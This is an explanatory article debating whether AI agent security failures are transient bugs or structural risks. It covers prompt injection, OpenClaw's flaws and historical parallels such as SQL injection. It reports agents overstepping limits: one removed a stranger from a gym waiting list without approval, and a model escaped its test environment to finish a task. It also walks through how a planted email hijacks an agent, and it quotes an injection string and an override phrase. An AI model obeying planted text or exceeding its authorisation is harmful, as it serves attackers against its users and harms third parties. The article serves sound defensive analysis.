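# Whether the failures of AI agents are early bugs or structural risks

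## What AI agents are, how they fail, and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task by acting through other software. It opens emails, fills in web forms, edits files or runs commands, and after each action it chooses the next one. Examples include coding assistants, the agents built into some web browsers, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Agents have failed often since they came into wide use. Attackers have hijacked them with planted text, and some agents have done things that their users never asked for. Some of the people who build and study agents regard these failures as early bugs that patches, better models and experience will remove. Others think that part of the risk comes from how language models process text, from the access that makes agents useful, or from autonomy itself,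 so engineering can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

The word "agent" was vague for years. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of large language models (LLMs), once collected 211 definitions of it. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

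### How an agent works

A language model takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it produces text and nothing else. Suppose, then, that a user asks an email assistant to write an out-of-office reply for next week. The model has no access to the mailbox. Between the two sits the harness, ordinary software that holds the user's credentials and runs the loop:

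1. The harness puts together a text for the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools, such as one for opening messages and one for saving an automatic reply, and the user's request.
2. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here it might request the latest messages, to find out who is covering for the user.
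3. The harness checks whether the user's settings permit the action and, if they do, carries it out. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers, the model never runs anything itself.
4. The harness adds the result, in this case the text of the emails, to everything that came before, and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model reads the longer text and either produces another tool call, perhaps to save the finished reply, or writes a closing message to the user, at which point the loop ends.

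The context window is the text that the model reads on each pass. After a few rounds it holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier tool calls and their results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, classes the developer's and the user's words as trusted and tool results as untrusted, because nobody on the user's side controls what a web page or an incoming email contains. A conventional program can take in different inputs through separate channels, but an agent's model processes them all as a single sequence, with text markers between them.

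An agent's loop is simple, and most of the engineering is in the software around it, called the harness. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page, puts the loop at six lines of code and a real harness at thousands. The harness determines which tools the agent has, what enters the context window, and which actions run silently, wait for a person's approval or never run. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for only the model's instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the environment as separate components. A well-trained model can still do damage if the software around it gives it too much access.

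That reach also makes an agent's errors different from a chatbot's. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. An agent with access to a bank account may turn the same error into a payment that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

### Four kinds of failure

Some failures are ordinary software flaws in the harness and don't involve the language model. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to read the settings in a project folder before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so an attacker who had written the settings could run code on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company fixed this by changing the harness to read the settings only after the user agreed.

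Model mistakes are errors of understanding or judgement. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that misinterprets an instruction and deletes files still in use because their names match the word "old". In such a case, the harness correctly executes a bad request from the model.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in what the model reads so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. In direct injection, the text arrives as part of the user's own prompt. The user need not be hostile. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prepared prompt that made the agent send out secret credentials. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the agent fetches. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV telling a recruiter's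 scoring system to approve it for interview. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes him under that name.) Indirect injection is the more serious problem for agents because much of their work is reading other people's text.

An agent overreaches when it exceeds what its user authorised. This can happen without an attacker, often while the agent is doing exactly what the user wanted. In August 2026 Australian media reported on a man who had asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and used this to remove a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, said in an official notice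 that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

Progress in AI affects mistakes and overreach differently, although the two can look alike from outside and official guidance tends to group them together. Anthropic reports that less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. If this is right, a better model could delete the wrong files less often and still remove more strangers from waiting lists. Anthropic supports the point with anecdotes from its own use, not rates. In one, a model escaped its restricted test environment to finish a task. But Anthropic sells increasingly capable models, so it has little reason to invent this observation.

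### A planted email, followed through the loop

On December 22, 2025, OpenAI published a demonstration of indirect injection against the agent in its own web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The agent views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. To find its weaknesses, OpenAI had trained a language model to attack it, using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker could test a planted text on a simulation of the agent, study a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the text several times before finalizing it.

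One of the attacks it found begins with an email to the user containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Nothing happens until the user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. At that point the context window holds only what the developer and the user have written. The agent then opens the latest unread message, a reasonable step when handling someone's mail, and the harness returns the contents. The attacker's untrusted text is now in the same sequence as the user's request, and on its next pass the model treats the attacker's instructions as authoritative. It produces the actions that write and send the letter, and the harness performs them because this agent can send email. The chief executive receives the user's resignation, and the agent never writes the out-of-office reply.

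The attacker in this story could not send mail from the user's account, so he tricked the agent into sending it for him. He did not steal a password or break any software. Security specialists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against this class of attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, which reviews the demonstration's screenshots, notes that the updated agent detects the planted email as an attempted injection. Both sides of the dispute can cite this episode. OpenAI found and fixed the flaw itself, as makers of maturing software do, but in the same announcement it called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Zenity Labs, part of a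 firm that sells security for agents, objected that such training covers only attacks already seen. A single staged attack and its repair cannot settle the dispute, particularly as OpenAI did not disclose how often the attack had worked or how many variations the update could stop.

### What "transient" and "structural" mean

A transient fault is one that sustained engineering can remove while the agent keeps its functions. The settings flaw in Claude Code was transient because the repair took nothing away from users. A structural risk persists despite sustained engineering, but it may do so for different reasons, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish these reasons.

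The risk may be impossible to remove, even in principle. David C argues this by contrasting prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Developers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never runs a user's input as an instruction. He says language models have no such boundary between instructions and data to enforce, so prompt injection may never have an equivalent cure. He hedges this claim ("may never", "a good chance") and limits it to current models. The security researchers Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier do the same, writing in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that the problem might be unsolvable in today's models. Even the strongest version of the claim is therefore about the current design of language models, and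 would no longer apply if a different design replaced it.

A risk can also be removable, but only by making the agent less useful. An email assistant that never opens messages from strangers is safe from any attacks in them, but it can't help with much of a user's mail. OpenAI advises people to run the Atlas agent logged out of their accounts whenever the task allows. Zenity Labs replies that many of the most useful tasks, from sorting support tickets to handling mail, require a login. Wang and colleagues tested for this trade-off by running eight defences on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds along the way, for instance by following a configuration file. None combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. Defences that policed the agent's actions often either raised its running costs, up to three times the undefended level, or refused so early that the agent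 became unusable for complex tasks. Raghavan and Schneier summarise the trade-off as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." The experiment supports that as a description of existing defences, but it does not prove that the trade-off is permanent.

Other risks have a workable remedy, but people's incentives discourage them from using it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company that installs an agent to handle purchasing. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent then inherits all of that access and can approve payments. The company could have limited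 the damage by following the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its current task needs, but skipped it solely because it was inconvenient.

Willison (2025) fears that such habits will set in, and endorsed an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies the idea of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. Diane Vaughan coined the phrase for organisations that ignore safety rules, get away with it, and come to treat the unsafe practice as normal. SQL injection is a precedent for a flaw that did harm for years although developers knew how to fix it. According to David C, the attack was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches had done enough damage to prompt the change, and the attack is now rare.

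Participants in the debate often use "structural" in different senses without noticing. A developer who reports that attacks succeed less often than last year has shown that the risk is smaller, but has not answered a critic who says that no guarantee is possible. That critic may agree with Willison that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining one per cent. Even if an engineer designs an agent that injection cannot hijack, the agent may not be able to do useful work, and companies may choose a more convenient one. A complete defence against injection would also have done nothing for the stranger on the gym's waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "structural risks" in another sense, to mean failures that spread through the connections between agents and tools. Better validation at those connections might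 prevent some of these failures, so they are not all structural in the sense of lasting.

### Who takes which side, and what depends on it

The companies that build agents are closest to the optimistic view. OpenAI wants users to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, told users that the way to achieve this is through automated attack-finding, further training and fast responses (Fortune, 2025). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to eliminate the risk, and Anthropic says its own safeguards "are not a guarantee". Both claim that the risk can become small enough to accept. The critics are mostly security people: David C, Raghavan and Schneier, Willison, Rehberger, and firms such as Zenity, which have a commercial interest in the danger, as the developers do in fixing it.

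Some in both camps support a middle position, which accepts that attackers will sometimes fool the model and relies on the surrounding system to limit the consequences. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company's software caps the refunds. David C is far more pessimistic about the model but also recommends using ordinary software to enforce fixed rules on what the system may do.

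Organisations have to decide what to entrust to agents before this dispute is settled. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give its model enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. It thought failures had become steadily less likely, while the damage one could do kept growing. The same month the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If the failures are early bugs, a hospital or a bank can follow that advice for now and plan to widen its agents' access as the software matures. If prompt injection cannot be fixed in current models, waiting for a patch is pointless, and, as David C suggests, a language model may not belong in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Where making agents safer makes them less useful,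 the right balance will differ from task to task. Where engineers have already developed remedies that go unused, customers and regulators may be best placed to change the outcome.

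## The case that agents are immature software and will be fixed

The people who expect agents to become safe argue mainly from the history of software. New programs have many security flaws, popular ones attract attackers and researchers, and over the years developers fix most of the flaws those people find. Peter Steinberger, the programmer who created OpenClaw, made this argument in February 2026, while security researchers were publishing flaw after flaw in his agent. "Every software has bugs," he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. He found the sudden attention tiresome but useful, since it gave him free security research. He also thought OpenClaw had proved that people want such an assistant, so more researchers would work on making one safe, and "eventually we'll figure it out".

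Steinberger claimed progress on prompt injection, but not a cure. He had put his own bot in a public Discord chat room and kept private only the file that gives it its personality. People tried to trick the bot into revealing the file, and it replied with mockery. He credited the training that recent models receive to recognise such tricks. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions used to work, he said, but an attacker now has to try much harder, though success is "still possible". Weak models are still easy to trick, and his documentation warns users against them. The Discord test is weak evidence, because he gave no count of the attempts and the attackers had nothing to gain except a file. He also agreed with his interviewer that as models improve, attacks get harder but a successful one does more damage.

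When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He compared the moment to "computer viruses in the early 2000s", when the public had to learn responsible habits while the technology and its protections developed. Willison (2025) reproduces his post in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, hoped for a time when "the everyday user doesn't really worry about it that much". *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a mostly pessimistic essay from Second Thoughts, quotes Wen and describes this as a modest goal.

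Older software did reach that goal, however. These three men expect the risk to fall until people live with it as they live with computer viruses. None of them promises an agent that nobody can hijack, which would be much harder to defend. How well the comparison supports them depends on what ended or reduced the earlier problems.

### SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up a user by the name that a visitor types into a form. A programmer can write the lookup in either of these ways:

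```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

The upper line inserts the visitor's text directly into the command. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the opening quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then returns every user whose name is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is the whole table.

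The lower line is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a question mark where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The command is already fixed when the database reads the name, so the database can only compare the visitor's text with the names on file. It finds nobody called `' OR '1'='1` and returns nothing. The protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works equally well against strings no attacker has thought of yet, and it removes none of the website's functions.

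The hacker magazine *Phrack* published an early description of SQL injection in December 1998. Java programmers had been able to prevent the attack with parameterised queries since 1997, but PHP, which many small websites used, gained them for the popular MySQL database only in 2004. According to David C, the attacks nevertheless peaked around 2010. Criminals were still using SQL injection in 2023, when they stole data from more than two thousand organisations through MOVEit, a file-transfer product. Optimists can fairly cite SQL injection as a serious flaw that engineers learned to eliminate, though programmers were slow to adopt the remedy.

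### Memory corruption

Programs written in C and C++ can write past the end of the memory they have reserved. If a program reserves 64 bytes for a name and copies in 200 without checking the length, the extra bytes overwrite adjacent memory. That memory may include the return address, where the processor continues when the current routine ends. An attacker who controls the extra bytes can replace that address with the location of their own code, and the processor runs it. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in November 1988 partly by this method.

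Engineers had no equivalent of the parameterised query, because too much existing software relied on how freely C lets programs use memory. They added obstacles for attackers instead. In 1998 a tool called StackGuard began placing a secret value, known as a canary, in front of the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the canary, and the program stops. In August 2004 Microsoft added Data Execution Prevention to Windows XP, which used the processor to refuse to run anything in areas of memory meant for data. Attackers got round it by stringing together fragments of the program's own code. Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, began loading parts of programs at random locations to make those fragments harder to find. Attackers then looked for flaws that leaked the locations.

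Each layer of defence made attacks harder but left the underlying flaw in place. In 2019 Microsoft's engineers reported that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities the company patched each year were still memory-safety errors. The fuller remedy is to write programs in languages that check for invalid memory accesses or rule them out, such as Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015. Google wrote much of its new Android code in such languages, and reported that memory-safety errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024.

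Memory errors may be a closer parallel for agents than SQL injection, and they support a more modest optimism. Computers became far harder to break into through memory errors even though nobody could guarantee that a given C program was free of them. But that progress took more than three decades after the Morris worm.

### Windows before and after 2002

Windows 95 had to run programs written for MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system from the early 1980s, and those programs relied on being able to change any file on the machine. Second Thoughts recounts that removing this access would have broken thousands of products, so Microsoft and the antivirus companies could only block one technique at a time. Early viruses attached their code to the end of a program, so antivirus software began checking whether program files had grown. The Chernobyl virus was then written to hide in unused gaps in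 the middle of files, which left their length unchanged. By one estimate, it infected sixty million computers.

Microsoft never repaired this in Windows 95. Instead, it spent years moving customers to Windows NT, a separate operating system first released in 1993 that could restrict what each user and program could access. Most households made the move only with Windows XP, released in October 2001. Even then, most home users ran XP with full administrator rights for convenience, which gave up much of the protection.

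In January 2002, after a year of damaging worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in a memo called *Trustworthy Computing* to put security ahead of new features. The company halted much of its work on Windows for about two months to train its developers and review their code. The Blaster worm still spread through Windows machines in August 2003 by exploiting a memory overflow. A year later, Microsoft shipped Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on the firewall by default and added the execution protection described above.

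Willison disputes Stuckey's account of this period. He thinks the average user never learned to avoid viruses, and that the fight against them continues, with much more success on phones, whose makers tightly limit what an app can do. If he is right, restrictions on software did more against viruses than responsible habits did, and those restrictions also took some freedom from the owner. An iPhone app cannot search every file on the device, which is roughly what people install OpenClaw to do on their computers.

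### OpenClaw's first months

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, began in November 2025 as Steinberger's weekend project. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can execute commands, read and write files, and send messages. On GitHub, a code-hosting site where users give stars to projects they like, it passed 100,000 stars in January 2026 and 250,000 by March, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports about 388,000 by August 26.

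The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Users command OpenClaw's agent through a program called the gateway, and a browser control page stores the token, a kind of password, for connecting to it. The page accepted a gateway address from a web link without checking it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the token. An attacker therefore only had to get the user to click a link that gave the attacker's server as the gateway. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the user's real gateway and run commands on the machine. Steinberger described the flaw in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), and released the fix on January 30.

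The flaw was fixed quickly. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* says the security firm DepthFirst discovered it in late January and the patch came shortly before public disclosure. Security vendor Hive Pro's notice, *One Click to Compromise*, dates the first disclosure to January 26, which would mean the fix took four days. The flaw did not involve the language model, and fixing it removed nothing users needed. In February, another flaw, nicknamed ClawJacked, let a malicious website take over the connection to an agent running on the visitor's computer. Version 2026.2.26 fixed it.

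Another weakness came from how people installed the agent. OpenClaw required no password for connections from the same machine. Some users placed its gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on, but misconfigured it, so every outside visitor appeared to be local. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* puts the number of exposed control panels in the hundreds. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly got into some of these installations and obtained access keys, Slack accounts and months of chat history. He could also run commands with full administrator rights.

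Steinberger was annoyed at first, because his documentation told people not to put the panel on the public internet. But the software allowed it, so it counted as a vulnerability, and he says it took him a while to accept "that's how the game works". OpenClaw's security programme now lists a gateway login as required by default, and users can run a command that audits their settings. The project also made O'Reilly its lead security adviser.

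The marketplace was a harder problem. OpenClaw users extend their agents with "skills", packages of instructions and code that they download from a site called ClawHub. On February 1, 2026, the firm Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent, of which 335 belonged to a single campaign. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the malicious skills usually looked legitimate, but their prerequisites included downloading an archive or running a script from elsewhere. Criminals reached OpenClaw's marketplace within about three months of the project's start, whereas Second Thoughts estimates that personal computers had been on sale for ten to fifteen years before viruses became a serious problem.

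Within days of the audit, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill. ClawHub, the skill marketplace, computes a fingerprint of each package and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If the package is new, a Google language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what the code does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill changes.

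The announcement openly listed the limits of scanning. A virus scanner has no signature for a skill that tells the agent in plain English to do harm, and a clean result does not mean a skill is safe. A model also reads each skill, but an attacker who wrote the skill might fool that model as well as the agent. O'Reilly had already warned of a separate risk in January, while the project was still called Moltbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he said that anyone who takes over a respected developer's account inherits its reputation and download counts.

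By spring, security reports were arriving faster than volunteers could read them. In *State of the Claw*, a talk he gave when the project was five months old, Steinberger counted 1,142 advisories, or 16 to 17 a day, 99 of them marked critical. The project had published about 469 and closed 60 per cent of the total, leaving some 450 open. He thought many of the reports came from AI tools, but a person still had to inspect each one. Few arrived with a usable fix, and hurried repairs could break the product.

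Steinberger also objected to judging the project by severity scores. He said one flaw with the maximum score affected a reduced-permissions setup that hardly anyone used. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is sound, and a raw count of advisories doesn't measure danger either. The same caution applies to his own side, because a high share of closed advisories doesn't show that the software is safe.

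The project has since adopted many of the routines of mature software. OpenClaw aims to fix critical flaws within 7 days, high-severity ones within 30 and medium ones within 90, though these targets don't show how often the maintainers meet them. According to OpenClaw's roadmap, *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, the maintainers also turn past flaws into search patterns, 148 at the time of writing, and run them on each proposed change to the code. The search catches reintroduced mistakes, and ideally close variants of them, before release. Software projects improve this way, and nothing about a language model prevents the method from working on the code around the model.

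### What the patches left in place

The same roadmap shows a limit to ordinary fixes. A new library, fs-safe, keeps a plugin that should write only in its own folder from going outside it. But a plugin with permission to run arbitrary commands can still use them to reach other files, and running commands is a large part of what OpenClaw is for.

Web addresses raise a similar difficulty. Outsiders rarely choose which addresses an ordinary web service contacts, so developers can treat such requests with suspicion. But an agent routinely fetches pages suggested by a person or a piece of text. The maintainers first checked each address before fetching it. This failed because a site's name can point to a harmless machine during the check and to a sensitive internal one a moment later. They now route traffic through a proxy, which can apply the user's rules as each connection is made. Some traffic,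 including connections from separate programs that the agent starts, can still bypass the proxy.

OpenClaw can ask for approval before it runs a command, but the requests come faster than anyone can read them, so users switch them off after a few minutes. Steinberger says every engineer he knows runs coding agents with the permission checks disabled, because otherwise they can't get work done. When the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, users complained, according to GitHub. Steinberger called it "a hard game" to make the default both convenient and safe enough.

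A security layer added around an agent can have early bugs of its own. In March 2026 NVIDIA introduced NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw for companies with a separate security layer, which the original lacked, according to Trend Micro's *What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can’t Fix*. Steinberger tested it with an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities and reported several ways to escape it. Developers can probably fix those. An agent that reads private data, takes in material from strangers and can send messages out poses a more basic risk, which Steinberger treated in his talk as inherent to powerful agents, including OpenClaw.

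According to Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction. He thinks the developers may work hard to fix vulnerabilities but can't easily solve the problem that the agent acts on its own, which is also its appeal. The maintainers write that they are "not going to promise risk-free agents". So even in the optimists' best-documented case, the maintainers expect some risk to remain.

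### How developers patch a model

A model's tendency to be deceived comes from its training, so no one can correct it by editing a line of code. The closest equivalent to a patch is more training. OpenAI has described this process for Atlas as a repeating cycle, which includes the attacking model that produced the resignation letter.

The attacker tests its planted texts on a simulated agent and revises them, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the harms it worries about, such as a bank transfer, take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Most earlier automated attackers could get an agent to produce a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call, whereas OpenAI's could lead an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that the company's human testers and outside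 researchers had not reported.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against these attacks, prioritizing attacks that currently work. In December 2025 it sent a version trained this way to all Atlas users. Its engineers also use records of successful attacks to find where to improve the monitoring and safety instructions around the model. When the company sees criminals use a new technique, it can put that technique through the same cycle.

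OpenAI has some advantages over its adversaries. Its own attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders never see, and the company can spend far more computing power on the search than most criminals can. The attacker also improves whenever OpenAI's models do. Willison, who doubts that guardrails can ever suffice, grants that a company watching its whole user base can spot a new attack and shorten its useful life, though this doesn't protect the people it hits first. He also tested a safeguard in the Atlas browser that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away, but the agent kept working on GitHub and on a banking site.

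OpenAI claims the cycle can "materially reduce real-world risk". The announcement gives no measurement of the reduction, although developers' tests elsewhere show attacks succeeding less often than they once did. In the same passage, the company says prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and concedes that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. The admission deserves some weight because OpenAI sells the browser and would gain a great deal from announcing a solution.

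Retraining is also a less complete fix than the word "patch" suggests. The repair of CVE-2026-25253 stopped OpenClaw's control page from sending its token to unchecked addresses, which closed that route whatever the attacker wrote in the link. Retraining only makes an agent less likely to obey texts that resemble the ones it trained on. OpenAI can only estimate, by attacking the agent again, how far that resistance extends to other texts.

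### Whether the comparison needs a boundary

Critics of the historical argument point to this difference. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* observes that SQL injection and memory corruption both trick a system into running an attacker's data as instructions. The industry became good at preventing this through methods that separate data from instructions, such as parameterised queries and Data Execution Prevention. Sophos argues that language models cannot tell the two apart, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre rejects the comparison with SQL injection for much the same reason.

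Second Thoughts applies the objection to Windows. By 1995 computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft's long and expensive task was to move its customers to one. Nobody has such a design for AI. The essay acknowledges some good research on secure agents, but finds that every technique so far either limits what the agent can do or makes attacks take more work without preventing them.

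This defeats the simple version of the optimists' argument, that prompt injection will disappear as SQL injection did because such flaws always do. Those flaws disappeared where engineers could enforce a boundary, not simply because time passed. OpenClaw's record fits this explanation, since the faults that disappeared within days were in conventional code, where a programmer could state exactly what the software must refuse.

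Optimists have a better argument in the history of memory corruption. Stack canaries and randomized memory addresses forced attackers to guess, which made many attacks impractical for years before better languages arrived, even though C programs still didn't separate data from instructions. Retraining might do the same for agents. The parallel is limited because engineers can calculate the odds of guessing a random canary, but nobody can yet calculate the odds that a previously unseen paragraph will make a model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker also can't use a persuasive argument to make a processor skip the canary check.

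OpenAI's comparison with scams does not depend on a boundary. Companies function even though a good liar can fool their employees. But this is partly because people can be held accountable for what they do, and Willison notes that an AI system cannot. He lets a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because a friend who abused that trust would face social consequences. A con artist also has to deceive each employee separately, whereas text that hijacks one copy of an agent has a good chance of hijacking many others running the same model.

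Another reply is that the boundary can go around the model instead of inside it. OpenClaw's proxy and its refusal to install quarantined plugins are traditional, enforceable boundaries that apply regardless of what the model has read. They can determine which addresses the agent may contact and which packages it may load, but not whether the user wanted a particular email sent. The maintainers phrase that question as "did I want this to happen?", and OpenClaw is experimenting with approvals that take the current task into account. For users of OpenAI's models, it already offers a version in which a separate reviewer agent, also a language model, replaces the human who would have clicked "approve".

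## The case that prompt injection follows from how language models read text

A reviewer agent that approves another agent's actions is also a language model, and it reads text the same way. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributes prompt injection to that way of reading. If he is right, more training and more reviewers can make attacks rarer, but no patch to current models will end them.

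### The inherently confusable deputy

Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and data differently. In a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model treats the user's request, an incoming email and any instruction hidden in the email the same way, using them all to predict the next token.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. Suppose a print service runs with an administrator's rights and prints any file a user names, including files the user isn't allowed to open. Its programmer can make the service check the user's own permissions first. Programmers can't add such a check to a language model, because nothing in its calculation ties a sentence to the rights of the person who wrote it. Filters that block known attack phrases help little, since an attacker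 can reword a request endlessly. Marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, but the model itself doesn't separate data from instructions. David C advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the writer of an email that the model reads can use every tool the model can call.

Many researchers now share his conclusion. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of how attackers construct injections, reports that the field broadly regards prompt injection as containable but not solvable.

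David C describes the basic design accurately, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the design alone. A model that only predicts the next token could still learn that an email containing a planted command is likely to be followed by a reply that ignores the command, and developers train models to do this. The dispute is therefore about how reliably a model can learn to tell planted commands from legitimate ones when nothing enforces the distinction.

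### The inseparability theorem

In June 2026, three independent researchers set out to prove mathematically that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in language models of the current kind (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*).

In this argument, the model's input is trusted text *s*, written by the developer, followed by untrusted text *u*. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the word "send" starts out identical in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. The model then processes these lists through many layers, and the intermediate results are its inner states. From these states it produces a probability for each possible action, including control decisions such as refusing a request, authorising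 a tool call or writing to the agent's memory.

Semantic-faithful control is a proposed requirement that control decisions depend on what untrusted text means and not on how someone has encoded it. If two untrusted texts *u* and *u′* have the same meaning, the model must give every control decision the same probability whether *u* or *u′* follows the text *s*. For example, adding a string of meaningless characters to an email should not change which tools the agent uses.

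The proof begins with a guessing game. An observer sees one inner state and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when each is equally likely. The observer can do no better than to name the source that produces such a state more often. The error rate of this strategy is:

P = ½(1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart trusted and untrusted text lie inside the model. It is the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the probability that trusted text produces a state in the set and the probability that untrusted text does. TV ranges from 0, when both kinds of text produce the same states equally often and the observer is wrong half the time, to 1, when they never produce the same state and the observer is never wrong. With TV = 0.98, the error is ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, so the observer mislabels one state in a hundred, and no detector that sees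 only those states can do better.

That one per cent is an average over a given mixture of texts, but an attacker can choose texts that resemble trusted ones. If such texts lowered TV to 0.6, the error would rise to 20 per cent. Pant and colleagues include a version of the formula for this case but don't measure how far a real attacker could lower TV.

The next step concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of a text. Before it chooses an action, the model forms a weighted sum over the earlier positions in its context window:

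new state = (weighted content of trusted positions) + (weighted content of untrusted positions)

A model that gave zero attention weight to untrusted text could not summarise an email or answer a question about it. So in any useful agent, the attacker's words contribute to the internal state from which the agent chooses what to do.

Finally, training covers a finite number of examples, while the ways of expressing one meaning are practically unlimited. Damianakis and Psounis note that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ sequences of 50 tokens. A model that behaves correctly on its training examples may therefore still fail on others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working only inside such a model can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

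### How much the theorem proves

The proof establishes overlap only for the embeddings, before the model has taken context into account. The authors found that between 62 and 82 per cent of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in ordinary users' messages, depending on the model's vocabulary. But a model's decisions depend on later states, which can also reflect a token's position and the markers around it. The proof only assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap in those states.

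The paper assumes that the inner states a model produces for instructions and for user text overlap. It supports this with a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, comparing the states produced by 300 instruction texts with those produced by 300 user texts. The difference, measured with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, grew from 0.61 at the start of the network to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank to 0.76 at the end. This is weak evidence for overlap, because two sets of states can have a moderate discrepancy without sharing any point.

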